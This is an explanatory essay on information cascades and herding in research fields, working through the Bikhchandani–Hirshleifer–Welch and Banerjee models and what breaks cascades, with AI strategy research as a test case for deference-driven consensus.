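# Information cascades and herding in research fields, with AI strategy as a test case

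## What an information cascade is, and how a research field could have one

In an information cascade, the choices others have already made outweigh a person's own evidence, so their best choice is the same whatever that evidence is. Economists developed the idea around 1992 to explain why crowds settle on one option, often quickly and sometimes on a bad one, even when nobody is foolish or under pressure. They have since applied it to bank runs, surgical fashions, primary elections and the refusal of donated kidneys. Applying it to research fields is more speculative, although one of the original examples came from academic life.

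*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) illustrates a cascade with a paper submitted to one journal after another. The first referee reads the paper and recommends rejection. The referee at the second journal happens to learn of this, and should give it some weight, because referees are fallible and the first was probably about as competent as the second. Suppose the second journal also rejects the paper, and a third referee learns of both decisions. The third referee will reject the paper if they dislike it, and may reasonably reject it even if they like it, because two negative verdicts suggest that they have missed something. They are then in an information cascade, meaning that their decision no longer depends on their own judgment of the paper.

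A fourth referee who hears of three rejections learns no more from them than from the first two, because the third referee would have rejected the paper whatever it was like. If the fourth referee understands this, they are in the same position as the third and also reject the paper, as does the fifth. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch briefly ask whether a good paper could become unpublishable this way. They also note that only a cascade of rejection is possible in their example, because a single acceptance ends the process, whereas in most other settings a cascade can form around either choice.

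Each referee here does the right thing given what they know, but those who come later lose what they would have learned from an honest report of the third referee's reading. Banerjee (1992), who arrived at the same idea independently, calls this loss the "herd externality" in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*.

### The vocabulary

A *private signal* is what one person knows independently of others, such as a referee's own reading of a paper. It may be wrong. Its *precision*, p, is the probability that it is correct, so a signal with p = 0.5 is worthless and one with p = 1 is certain. The *public belief* is the probability that an outsider would assign after seeing everyone's choices but nobody's private signal. An editor who knows a paper's past rejections but has never opened it is such an outsider. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021),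 a survey of three decades of work on the subject, calls this the social belief.

An *information cascade* begins when the public belief favors one option so strongly that no private signal a person might plausibly receive would change their choice. In the simplest version of the model, two matching choices can be enough to start one. After that, the public belief stays the same however many people join, because their choices reveal nothing about their private signals. A *wrong cascade* is a cascade on the worse option, though everyone in it may have reasoned flawlessly. When a cascade is on the right option, the belief is true but still rests on the evidence of only a few people.

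A *herd* is a long run of people making the same choice, whatever the cause. Economists have used the word loosely, and what Banerjee calls herd behaviour is essentially what they now call a cascade, but a herd can form without a cascade. If people could see each other's signals as well as each other's choices, they would also end up agreeing, and on the right option, because the shared pool of evidence would keep growing. A cascade can also occur without a herd. For example, a research topic might be so crowded that a newcomer avoids it whatever they think of its merits. The newcomer chooses differently from the crowd, but the choice depends entirely on what others chose, so an observer can't learn the newcomer's own view from it.

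### Other reasons for a field to agree

An outside observer can see that researchers in a unanimous field agree, but not why. Several different processes could have produced the agreement. *Rational herding in financial economics* (Devenow and Welch, 1996) lists the ones that can lead investors to herd.

One is *reputational herding*, which means copying others because being wrong alone damages a reputation more than being wrong together. Devenow and Welch describe a 1990 model by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein in which able managers tend to receive similar signals, because they are tracking the same truth, while the signals of poor managers are unrelated noise. A manager whose investment fails when nobody else made it therefore looks like a poor one, while a manager who fails along with others can blame bad conditions. Even a good manager may then follow the crowd against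 their own judgement. Similarly, a junior researcher might privately think that the standard approach is broken and use it anyway. Unlike the third referee, who has actually been persuaded, this researcher would give a different answer in a secret ballot. Banerjee makes the same distinction, noting that people in his model keep all the returns from their own choices and have no employer to impress.

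Under *payoff complementarity*, an option becomes more rewarding because others have chosen it. Devenow and Welch's example is driving on the right-hand side of the road. A research topic with journals, jobs and colleagues works in a similar way, and a researcher can be right to join it even while believing that a neglected neighbouring topic is more promising. Secrecy would not change that choice. Distinguishing this from an information cascade requires asking what researchers think is true or important, separately from what they work on.

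People may also agree simply because many of them have seen the same good evidence. Devenow and Welch observe that a rush of investors into a "hot" stock may only mean that the same news reached them all and each acted alone. Shared evidence surely explains most of the agreement in much of settled science. To check, one can collect people's *independent impressions*, the views they would hold on their own evidence before adjusting for what others think. If those match the public consensus, no cascade is needed to explain it. But everybody's independent impression may rest on a single paper. Their agreement then provides no more evidence than that paper does, however many people share it, and an observer who treats each of them as separate confirmation is *double counting*.

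People may also herd because they like to agree. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) distinguishes an innate tendency to conform from the rational inference in a cascade, and cautions that both can produce very similar behaviour. In one experiment it cites, subjects herded more when they shared a social identity, which could reflect a taste for conformity more than updating on information. Bikhchandani and colleagues add sanctions against deviants as another cause, and concede that real cases usually mix several of these forces. They suggest that cascades can be distinguished by their fragility, since sanctions and complementarities should grow stronger as more people join.

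Whether a field is in a cascade depends on what happened to researchers' private signals, so finding that the field is uniform, or even uniform and mistaken, does little to establish one.

### Researchers in the queue

To carry the model over to research, one has to say who is in the sequence, what they choose, and what they privately know.

The sequence is the order in which researchers publicly commit to a position. They need not commit one at a time; Bikhchandani and colleagues think similar results hold as long as enough people choose after seeing others choose. Banerjee concedes that assuming each person knows the whole history of earlier choices is a strong assumption, but says it may hold in academic research. That seems fair, since researchers publish their positions with dates.

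Several things researchers do could count as the choice in a cascade. They adopt or reject a thesis, and the private signal is their own reading of the argument or the dataset. They pick topics, guided by a hunch about where the findings are. They cite a claim as established, where the relevant signal is what they would have made of the original source. They also make hiring decisions, which Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss. They write that later departments may interview new professors and make them offers because other departments are known to be interested, and that an outside offer helps a candidate get tenure. They suggest that the standing of an early-career "star" may be precarious for this reason.

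These choices fit the model unevenly, because a cascade requires that people see what others decided without seeing why. Hiring fits well, since the offer becomes known but the committee's reasons stay private. Citations also fit, since they show little of the citing author's reasoning. A thesis fits poorly, because it usually comes with pages of argument. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* explains that if every person truthfully reported their exact probability to the next, each report would reflect that person's private signal, and no cascade of reported beliefs could start. The survey shows how a cascade can still start if people talk in coarse categories, such as "probably right" or "probably wrong". It proposes the spread of scientific claims as a possible application, because reading original articles closely takes effort and scholars often rely on later descriptions of them.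 On this account, a field is at risk to the extent that its members adopt each other's conclusions without examining the reasoning.

In the basic model, everybody gets a signal without effort, and the people in a cascade override theirs. But a researcher has to spend days or months to get one. Bikhchandani and colleagues expect that when information takes effort to get, people will stop acquiring it once a cascade starts, and Banerjee expects that free-riding on other people's ideas would make herding worse. The typical participant in a scientific cascade would then be someone who never read the argument, rather than someone who read it, found it weak and went along. That is *deference*, which means holding a view because someone else holds it, without having checked the reasons. Deference is unavoidable and harmless when the people deferred to have checked the reasons separately, but it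 becomes a problem when they were deferring too.

### What the 1992 authors said about science

Neither founding paper is about science, and both mention it only briefly. On his second page, Banerjee lists academics who "work on a topic that is currently 'hot'" as an example of people influenced by what others are doing, alongside voters who follow opinion polls, but he offers no evidence for it. Topic choice is also the case where payoff complementarity is the most obvious rival explanation, since a hot topic has more readers and more money.

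Banerjee later raises a point against his own example of academia. Academics get most of their reward for being first, and being second is worth little more than being tenth. This should discourage herding, so he adds it to the model by giving the first person to find the right option a larger prize than everyone who follows. Herding still occurs, because people with a signal of their own give up on the larger prize and join once the number of followers behind some option passes a threshold. The threshold stays the same when the first prize is only slightly larger, but it rises as the followers' share shrinks towards nothing, so people hold out for longer. Banerjee accepts that high enough rewards for originality could eliminate herding, and he leaves open the empirical question of how steep the rewards are in a given field.

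Bikhchandani and colleagues state that the adoption of a scientific theory can cascade. They write that very few people have carefully examined the evidence that the earth is round, and that the rest accept it because others do. Even among physicists, few can examine the evidence on every major theory, so they must rely on other people's overall decisions rather than their arguments. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore predict that a theory's adoption will depend on the reputation of its early advocates.

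The premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Most people who take the roundness of the earth on trust have no contrary signal to suppress, and the chain of trust ends in many people who did look, so their deference is sound. The predicted correlation between reputation and adoption could appear with or without a cascade. Well-regarded scientists presumably earned some of their regard by being right, so their theories would spread faster even if every reader checked every step. Nearly thirty years later, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, by three of the same authors, still treats whether cascades occur in stated beliefs as an open empirical question.

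### AI strategy as a candidate

AI strategy is research on what to do about advanced AI, including when it will arrive, which risks matter most and which policies or research to pursue. *Framing AI strategy* describes it as research meant to inform interventions. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI strategy careers*, a guide for newcomers from about 2022, lists methods ranging from monitoring semiconductor supply chains to conceptual work on scenarios shortly before major advances in AI.

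AI strategy is a natural place to look for cascades for two reasons. First, outcomes arrive late, so somebody who took a position in 2015 on how AI would develop over the following decades could not expect to find out soon if they were wrong. Second, few people could check an argument on their own. *AI strategy careers* reports one expert's estimate that organisations with more than one member employed fewer than 20 people in total to work full-time on the big-picture questions. The guide warns that much of the field's thinking is unpublished or hard to make sense of independently, and relays advice to discuss the issues with "veterans". People might learn the veterans' reasons from these conversations, which would work against a cascade, or they might learn only the conclusions.

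A 2017 essay suggests how few researchers the field relied on. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, by the project manager of the AI strategy programme at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls the central questions "entangled and under-defined" and says that policy work must mostly wait until a very small number of researchers have sorted them out. The author, who has since marked the essay as no longer endorsed, holds up the philosopher Nick Bostrom as the model of such a researcher, but admits to having no idea how Bostrom does it. The essay adds that good work of this kind is easy to recognise once it is finished. Readers can recognise that a piece of work has brought order to a confusing subject without being able to tell whether it is right. If they could judge its conclusions as easily, they would have precise signals of their own, which would count against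 the cascade story.

Early essays may also have influenced what evidence later researchers collected, an effect the basic model leaves out. *Framing AI strategy* describes a frame as a set of cues about what to pay attention to and what to ignore. A researcher who adopts a frame from an early essay will collect evidence on the questions inside it and may never get a private signal about the alternatives.

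None of this shows that a cascade took place. A few early essays could have set the agenda of AI strategy because they were right, because funders liked them, or because dissent hurt careers. To show a cascade, one would need to find people whose own evidence pointed elsewhere, or would have if they had looked, and who followed the earlier choices because they took them as evidence. The open question is whether later researchers joined the consensus without adding any judgement of their own and, if so, whether they did this because they had inferred from others' choices that the matter was settled.

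## How a few weak signals come to decide everyone's choice

Suppose a new idea is equally likely to be sound or unsound, and researchers decide one after another whether to adopt it. Each has one private signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is correct with probability p. They see every earlier choice but none of the earlier signals, and they care only about being right. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this binary model in 1992 to show how a cascade starts. It leaves out almost everything about real research, but it is simple enough to solve exactly, so we can calculate how little evidence might lie behind a unanimous field.

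### From two matching choices to a cascade

The first four researchers are Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, names taken from *Information Cascades and Social Learning*. Ann has only her own signal to go on, so she adopts the idea if the signal is favourable and rejects it otherwise. Anyone who sees her choice can work out her signal.

Suppose Ann adopts the idea. If Bob's signal is also favourable, he adopts it too. If his signal is unfavourable, he has one favourable signal and one unfavourable one. A sound idea produces that pair with probability p(1 − p) and an unsound idea with the equal probability (1 − p)p, so Bob is back to a 50% chance that the idea is sound. If we assume for now that people in a tie follow their own signal, Bob then rejects the idea, and his choice reveals his signal just as Ann's did.

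Carol is the first person who might ignore her signal. Suppose Ann and Bob both adopted, so she knows that both had favourable signals, while her own is unfavourable. The probability of this combination is p²(1 − p) if the idea is sound and (1 − p)²p if it is unsound. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the idea is sound is

p²(1 − p) / [p²(1 − p) + (1 − p)²p] = p.

Her signal cancels one of theirs, leaving her with the equivalent of a single favourable signal. At p = 0.6, she thinks the idea is 60% likely to be sound, so she adopts it. If her signal had been favourable, she would have put the probability at 77% and also adopted it. She is in a cascade because she adopts the idea whichever signal she gets.

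Dan learns nothing from Carol's choice, just as the fourth referee learned nothing from the third. He weighs his own signal against Ann's and Bob's and also adopts. The thousandth researcher sees 999 adoptions but learns no more from them than Carol learned from the first two.

If Ann and Bob had chosen different options, their signals would have cancelled out, leaving Carol in Ann's position and Dan in Bob's. A cascade starts only when one option gets two choices ahead of the other. Lecture notes from Ohio State University, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Exchange as Informational Cascades*, compare this to deuce in tennis, where play continues until one player leads by two points.

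### How often the cascade is wrong

The deuce comparison makes it easy to calculate how often a cascade is correct. Starting from level, the next two researchers both have correct signals with probability p², and a correct cascade begins. Both have incorrect signals with probability (1 − p)², and a wrong cascade begins. Otherwise they split, and the next pair starts again from level. The probability that the cascade is correct when it finally comes is therefore

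p² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

which is about 0.69 at p = 0.6.

Bikhchandani and colleagues originally assumed that people in a tie toss a coin, and this makes cascades less reliable. If Ann adopts and Bob follows, he may have had a favourable signal, or he may have had an unfavourable one and adopted on the toss. Carol can't tell which, so two adoptions are weaker evidence than before. If her own signal is unfavourable, she now puts the probability that the idea is sound at (p + 1)/3, or about 53% at p = 0.6. That is still above one half, so she still copies. The first two researchers both choose correctly with probability p(1 + p)/2 and both choose wrongly with probability (1 − p)(2 − p)/2, so a cascade is correct with probability

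p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

or about 0.63 at p = 0.6. The lower figure comes entirely from the occasions when Bob's coin toss hid his signal.

The table compares both rules with a majority vote among 101 researchers who each report their signal honestly.

| Precision of each signal (p) | Correct cascade, tied people follow their own signal | Correct cascade, tied people toss a coin | Correct majority of 101 signals |
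|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 0.75 | over 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.86 | over 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.94 | over 0.99 |

The last column follows from Condorcet's jury theorem. *Jury Theorems* explains that if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, approaching certainty. It also calls the independence assumption highly problematic, even for voters who never talk to each other. Researchers who have read the same papers do not have 101 independent signals, so 0.98 is an optimistic benchmark for a real field.

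The first column shows how often people would be right if they ignored each other. Cascades do better in every row, so a researcher who joins one is more likely to be right than a researcher working alone, though less likely than if the group had used everything its members knew. The gain over working alone is tiny when signals are very noisy. According to the survey, if a signal is better than a coin toss by some small amount, a cascade is better than a coin toss by only about twice that amount.

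Bikhchandani and colleagues write that wrong cascades are remarkably likely even when signals are very informative. This seems overstated. At p = 0.9, a person deciding alone would be wrong 10% of the time, while a cascade is wrong about 6% of the time under their coin-toss rule and about 1% under the other rule. The model is much more worrying for a field where each person's reading of the evidence is only slightly better than a guess.

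Koessler and Ziegelmeyer (2000), in *Tie-breaking Rules and Informational Cascades*, argue that the 1992 result depends heavily on its tie-breaking rule, and that without this rule there are other equilibria in which cascades need not appear. Suppose that a tied person copies their predecessor with probability c. When Carol sees two adoptions and has an unfavourable signal, she believes the idea is sound with probability (p + (1 − p)c)/(1 + c). This equals p when c is 0, and (p + 1)/3 when c is one half. When c is 1, it equals one half, because Bob would have adopted whatever his signal was. His choice then gives Carol no evidence, so she is in a tie as well.

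According to the survey, a slight change to the parameters could remove the ties and would give similar results. That seems right about whether cascades occur, but less so about how often they go wrong, since the two rules differ by six percentage points at p = 0.6.

### How soon it starts

Under the coin-toss rule, when neither option is ahead, the next two researchers fail to start a cascade with probability p(1 − p). The probability of no cascade after an even number n of researchers is then (p(1 − p))^(n/2). Because p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, at most one sequence in 1,024 has no cascade after ten researchers, even when signals are almost worthless.

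If people follow their own signal when the evidence is tied, a pair makes opposite choices twice as often. With very noisy signals, about 3% of sequences then have no cascade after ten people, and it takes about twenty people to bring that share below 0.1%. Even so, according to the survey, fewer than four people on average act on their own signals before a cascade begins.

Cascades start earlier and are more reliable when signals are more precise, so early agreement in a field isn't by itself a bad sign. In the binary model, a field whose members judge well agrees sooner than one whose members are guessing, although both agree quickly.

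Bikhchandani and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a cascade must eventually begin when signals can take any finite number of values. If researchers kept acting on their own signals forever, later ones could eventually infer the truth almost perfectly from earlier choices. One more signal would then not change their decision, so they would ignore it. In practice, a cascade usually begins long before the choices have revealed the truth. With more than two possible signal values, two matching choices are not always enough to start a cascade, because somebody with an unusually strong signal may still choose differently.

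### The same evidence in a different order

Suppose two of four researchers have favourable signals about an idea and two have unfavourable ones. If the favourable signals come first, Ann and Bob adopt the idea, and Carol, Dan and everyone after them copy that choice. If the unfavourable signals come first, everyone rejects the idea, even though the evidence is the same. Had the four shared their signals, the evidence would have been tied in either order, and the fifth researcher would have followed their own signal.

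More evidence doesn't help once the cascade has started. If two favourable signals come first and a hundred unfavourable ones follow, all 102 researchers adopt the idea. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people who could see each other's signals would behave the same way until the cascade began, but would switch once enough contrary signals had accumulated.

Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that when early chance events have produced a mass behaviour, it can be futile to look for grand causes. In this model, a field may have adopted an idea simply because the first two people to look at it both happened to be impressed. A historian who looks for the reason in the idea's merits, or in what the times demanded, may not find it there.

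### The two-signal principle

The survey's two-signal principle is a general limit on how much choices can reveal. Under suitable conditions, the public belief never contains more evidence than about two copies of the strongest private signal anyone could receive.

To see why, suppose the public belief favours an idea by less than one such signal. Somebody with a strong enough signal against the idea would still reject it, so each choice reveals some evidence, but at most one strong signal's worth. Once the public belief favours the idea by more than one strong signal, no private signal can outweigh it, so everyone adopts the idea and their choices add no evidence. The public belief therefore can't pass two strong signals, because it stops growing once it passes one, and the choice that takes it past one adds at most one more.

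At p = 0.6, one favourable signal multiplies the odds that an idea is sound by 1.5. Two raise the odds from 1 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. The public belief stops there if people whose evidence is tied follow their own signals. If they toss a coin instead, it stops at odds of about 1.71, equivalent to one and a third favourable signals.

This limit matters less when the strongest possible signal is stronger. If a careful reader can sometimes get evidence that multiplies the odds by 99, two such signals multiply them by nearly 10,000, and the limit is too high to matter. If the strongest evidence moves a reader only from 50% to 60%, unanimous agreement among any number of researchers justifies a belief of at most 69%. If signals can be arbitrarily strong, there is no limit. The limit applies only to choices, not to published data and arguments.

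Each person in the binary model chooses only once, whereas researchers publish repeatedly and keep coming across new evidence. Repeated publication and new evidence only partly solve the problem. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) models a group whose members receive new signals over time and watch each other's actions. When the signals follow a bell curve, a group of any size eventually learns more slowly than four people who share their signals. For any distribution of signals, the proportion of private information that actions transmit is at most a constant divided by the size of the group, so members of a larger group learn very little more from each other, even though the group has much more evidence.

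*The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025) shows that the slowest learner's speed has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the number of people, whatever strategies they use and whatever network connects them. The bound holds even if people use their choices to inform others instead of acting selfishly. To avoid mistakes, people must go along with their neighbours even when their own signals disagree, but to inform their neighbours they must sometimes act on their own signals. People in these models learn more slowly as a result, but the steady supply of new signals eventually leads them to the truth, whereas people in the binary model can be wrong forever.

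### Followers with no evidence of their own

In Banerjee's model, unlike the binary model, some people have no evidence of their own. The options are points on a line from zero to one, and exactly one of them pays off. Each person receives a signal with probability α, and the signal points to the right option with probability β. A wrong signal points to a random option, so two wrong signals will practically never match. People choose in turn and can see earlier choices, but not whether those choices were based on signals. By convention, somebody with no signal and nobody to copy picks zero, so that others can recognise a choice made without evidence.

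Suppose the first person picks an option X other than zero, the second person also picks X, and the third person has a signal for Y. The first person must have had a signal, and it was as likely to be right as the third person's. If the second person copied the first, X and Y are equally good bets. But the second person may also have had a signal for X, in which case X must be right, because two wrong signals would not point to the same option. That possibility makes X the better bet, so the third person picks X. Everyone afterwards does the same, unless their own signal matches an option that somebody has already chosen.

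The third person reasons correctly, even though the second person may have known nothing. A citation by someone who never read the paper could mislead later readers in the same way.

Banerjee calculates the probability that nobody ever finds the right option, however large the population:

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β)).

If half the people get signals and a fifth of the signals are right, the chance that nobody chooses the right option is two-thirds. If they couldn't see each other's choices, a tenth of them would find the right option, so in a large population somebody almost certainly would.

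Herding can still help the average person. In the remaining third of cases, nearly everyone in a large population ends up on the right option, because someone eventually gets a signal that matches it and the rest follow. The average person therefore succeeds about a third of the time when people can see each other's choices, compared with a tenth when they can't. Whether herding is worse depends on the goal. A diner who wants a good meal benefits from seeing where others are eating. But a research field may need only one group to find the right answer, provided that the others will recognise it, and such a field does better if its members search separately.

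### The herd externality

Banerjee also gives a simpler example. A hundred people choose between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out believing there is a 51% chance that A is better and a 49% chance that B is. Each then gets a private signal, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A arrives first and goes to A.

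The second person infers that the first person's signal favoured A, which cancels her own signal in favour of B. She falls back on the initial 51% and goes to A. She would also have gone to A if her signal had favoured it, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. All hundred people end up at A, although their signals taken together make it practically certain that B is better.

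The numbers in this story are extreme. If only one signal in a hundred favours A, the person who has it will be first in line only one time in a hundred. But the small initial lean towards A also matters in more ordinary cases. If B is better and the signals have a precision of 0.6, the group will still settle on A about 53% of the time, because a single choice of A starts a cascade when the two options are level, while B needs a lead of two. A field whose members start with a slight shared preference for one idea could easily settle on it against the evidence.

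Going to A raises the second person's chance of a good meal from 49% to 51%. If she had followed her own signal instead, the third person would have known that the first two signals cancelled out and would have gone to B, and so would everyone after that. Her choice therefore deprives the 98 people behind her of a nearly certain good meal. This loss is the herd externality, and she has no reason to take it into account because it doesn't affect her own dinner.

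Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing each other's choices. The same arrangement works in the binary model. Suppose p = 0.6 and the first 25 researchers must decide without seeing each other's choices. Each is right 60% of the time, though some could have done better by watching the others. Everyone after them can follow the majority of the 25 and be right about 85% of the time, compared with 69% in a cascade. The benefit goes to the later researchers, so it is hard to see why anyone who knew they would be early would volunteer.

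In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) study a planner who can try to correct the externality by controlling what people see and by paying them to dissent. In their model people occasionally receive very strong signals, so wrong herds always end, but they can last so long that the expected number of mistakes is infinite. For a broad class of signals, they prove that if this number is infinite without the planner, it stays infinite under any policy about what to reveal, even combined with a finite budget for subsidies.

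People who learn a lot about earlier choices rely on them and stop using their own signals, so their own choices reveal little. People who learn less reveal more but make more mistakes. Brandl and colleagues blame people's incentives rather than a shortage of information, because a planner who could dictate how people used their signals could solve the problem. They find that a planner with an unlimited budget could also solve it by offering ever larger subsidies for going against the crowd, arranged so that the amount actually paid is as small as the planner likes.

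### When the best-informed person goes first

So far everyone's signal has been equally precise, apart from the people in Banerjee's model who have no signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues also consider what happens when one person is a little better informed than the rest. They call such people fashion leaders, and the survey calls them influencers.

Suppose Ann's signal is slightly more precise than everyone else's. If she adopts an idea and Bob's signal is unfavourable, the two signals no longer cancel, because hers is stronger. Bob therefore copies her whether his own signal is favourable or not, and so does everybody after him. The field's unanimous view is then exactly as reliable as Ann's, because nobody else's signal has affected it.

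If Ann's precision is slightly lower than everyone else's, Bob follows his own signal when they disagree. Carol can then learn from both of them, and a cascade needs more evidence to start. Everyone from Carol onwards therefore does better. At p = 0.6, they are right about 66% of the time, compared with only slightly more than 60% if Ann's precision were slightly higher than everyone else's.

An expert who speaks first can also help. If Ann's precision were 0.9, everyone who copied her would be right 90% of the time, far more often than they would be through their own cascade. In the example above, she leaves later researchers worse off only if her precision is between 0.6 and about 0.66. A leader does harm when she is accurate enough for everyone to defer to her but not accurate enough to make up for what they would otherwise have found out. A prominent author writing about a new subject,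 on which nobody knows much yet, might well be such a leader.

Bikhchandani and colleagues concede that it is often unrealistic for the first person to decide everything, and they expect that with more varied signals the first person would only have disproportionate influence. They also assume that people know how precise each other's signals are. If researchers overestimate how much a leader knows, they may defer to someone no better informed than they are, and the resulting consensus would be even less reliable than the model implies.

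Bikhchandani and colleagues think the best-informed people are likely to act first. Everyone has a reason to wait and learn from others, but the people who already know the most gain the least by waiting. Their survey describes a 1997 model by Zhang in which people choose when to act and nobody knows how precise anyone else's signal is. The better someone's signal, the less time they are willing to wait. Nobody acts until the best-informed person does, and then everyone else immediately makes the same choice. A research field that behaved this way would reach consensus all at once, based on one person's evidence.

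Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least informed to decide first, though they doubt such an order would arise by itself. Some courts have imposed one. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, ancient Israel's high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, and the survey reports that US Navy courts still use a similar order.

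## What breaks a cascade in theory, and when none forms

A cascade that a million people have joined rests on no more evidence than one that has just started, so a small amount of new public information should be enough to overturn it. Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasized this *fragility*.

### A single public signal

Suppose Ann and Bob have adopted an idea, everyone since has copied them, and each private signal is right 60% of the time. Someone then publishes a result that counts against the idea, and everyone sees it. Before that, under the coin-toss rule of 1992, a researcher whose own signal was unfavourable would still have given the idea a 53% chance of being sound, so she would have adopted it. A published result that is right 54% of the time is enough to push that chance below one half. She now adopts the idea only if her own signal is favourable, so her choice reveals her signal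 and others can learn from it. This holds whether she is fourth in line or millionth.

If people with tied evidence follow their own signal instead, Bob's choice was better evidence, so the published result must be as precise as one private signal to break the cascade. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* uses a shock of this size to define a fragile cascade.

A broken cascade does not always reverse, because the next few choices may rebuild it. In the example above, under the coin-toss rule, a contrary result as precise as a private signal leads the group to reverse a wrong cascade about 47% of the time and to abandon a correct one about 21% of the time.

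Repeated releases do much better. Bikhchandani and colleagues give a numerical example in which each private signal is right with probability 0.75 and each public release is as informative as one private signal. Without any releases, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one release per 1,000 people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98. Most of that accuracy comes from the information in the releases themselves, since ten such signals pooled would point the right way about 95% of the time. If releases keep coming at some minimum rate, people eventually settle on the right option for good. In a research field, the releases might be replications or new datasets that everyone hears about.

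Their historical examples are less convincing. Iowa farmers in the 1930s knew about hybrid corn for an average of nine years before planting it, and Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that further evidence of its effectiveness ended a cascade of rejection. Among 84 growers in a New Mexico village, use of a hybrid rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers decided it tasted worse. But these farmers could also learn by growing or eating the corn themselves, which the model doesn't allow for.

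A fully rational cascade can resist only about one signal's worth of new evidence, so it is hard to blame a cascade for the long life of a weak idea. *Lock-in* means that a field keeps an idea despite evidence that would have stopped the field from adopting it at the start. If a field has kept an idea through several well-known contrary findings, either it has better reasons than its critics realise or something besides a simple cascade is keeping the idea in place.

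### Latecomers, changed circumstances and separate groups

A cascade can also break without a public announcement, for example when a better-informed person arrives late. At p = 0.6, under the coin-toss rule, a cascade is right 63% of the time, so a latecomer whose signal is right 64% of the time will go against the cascade if her signal contradicts it. If others know how well informed she is, they can learn from her choice, whichever way she goes.

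Even if they don't know, her dissent is a clue. The survey describes a 2009 model by Callander and Hörner in which people see how many chose each option, but not in what order. Siding with the minority can then be rational. An early choice would probably have attracted followers, so a lone dissenter probably came late and had strong evidence.

Overconfident people can also unintentionally make a cascade more accurate. Suppose each of the first ten researchers overrates their own signal so much that they ignore everyone else. Their choices then reveal ten signals, and at p = 0.6 the cascade that follows is right about 77% of the time. If nobody is overconfident and people follow their own signals when the evidence is tied, the figure is 69%.

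People may also return to their own signals because they suspect that the world has changed. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this to explain fads. In their example, private signals are correct 90% of the time. After the 100th person chooses, there is a 10% chance that the better option is redrawn at random. Half of these redraws leave it unchanged, so the chance of a real change is 5%.

Before this point, someone with a contrary signal would still think the popular option 63% likely to be right, and would copy it. The possibility of a change lowers that figure to just under 49%, so the 101st person follows her own signal. If she and the next person both have contrary signals, a cascade starts in the other direction. The probability of a reversal is above 9.35%, nearly twice the probability that anything has changed. If people could see each other's signals, their behaviour would change only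 about as often as conditions did.

These reversals are less arbitrary than the word "fad" suggests. In about half of those that begin with two contrary signals, the better option has stayed the same and the original cascade was wrong. In about 40%, people are following a real change, and in only about 10% are they abandoning an option that was right all along. Suspecting a change is useful mainly because it leads people to reconsider the original choice.

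Contact between groups can have a similar effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues imagine one cascade in France, an opposite one in Britain, and a person who can see both. The evidence behind the two cascades cancels out, so that person uses their own signal. If both countries see that choice, it may break one of the cascades. At p = 0.6, under the coin-toss rule, two separate groups settle on opposite options about 47% of the time.

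Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be better to keep groups apart and combine them later. A newcomer who followed the majority of eleven separate groups would be right about 82% of the time, compared with 63% for someone who followed a single group. This works only if the groups reached their conclusions separately.

### When early news does harm

Public information can do harm if it is released before anyone has chosen, but once a cascade has started it can only help the people who come later, because they were learning nothing from each other's choices.

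In a simple case from the survey, somebody announces a public signal slightly more precise than a private one before Ann chooses. Everyone, including Ann, follows it, just as they would follow a slightly better-informed first researcher, and the group ends up less reliable than it would have been in a cascade without the announcement. A preliminary finding that reaches a whole field before anyone has worked on the question could have the same effect.

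Even a public signal too weak to start a cascade can leave people worse off. Bikhchandani and colleagues construct an example in which private signals can be bad, middling or good, and the public signal is right only 51% of the time. Without the public signal, the first person rejects the option only after a bad private signal, so a rejection tells the second person that the signal was bad. If the public signal is unfavourable, the first person also rejects after a middling private signal, and the second person can no longer tell which private signal led to the rejection. The second person's expected gain is about 27% lower than without the public signal.

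Bikhchandani and colleagues built this example to show that such harm is possible, and it depends on a first person who is almost indifferent to begin with. After a middling signal, that person sees a 56% chance that the option is good, just above the break-even point of 55.5%. Still, they doubt that health authorities should rush to publish sketchy findings about foods such as oat bran, though they expect strong evidence, such as that on smoking, to benefit everyone.

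### When wrong cascades cannot last

Wrong cascades do not last if everyone can see everyone else's signals. According to the survey, seeing only some predecessors' signals is much like having a more precise signal of your own, which makes wrong cascades rarer but doesn't rule them out.

People can also escape a cascade if their choices are fine-grained enough to reveal what they believe. In the binary model, a researcher who is 53% sure of an idea and one who is 99% sure both adopt it. In Ho Lee showed in 1993 that cascades can disappear when people choose from a continuous range. *On the Robustness of Herds* (Chari and Kehoe, 2002) gives the example of investors who decide how much to invest. A slightly better signal leads to a slightly larger investment, so later investors can work out each signal from the amount.

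Even a few extra options can make a mistaken herd less likely. In *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, Eyster and Rabin (2010) calculate how often rational people could settle on fully endorsing a false idea. If the strongest contrary signal anyone could receive would make them 95% sure the idea was false, the probability of such a herd is at most about 5% with two options and about 1% with four evenly spaced ones. The limit is lower with four because people must be surer before they all choose the most extreme option.

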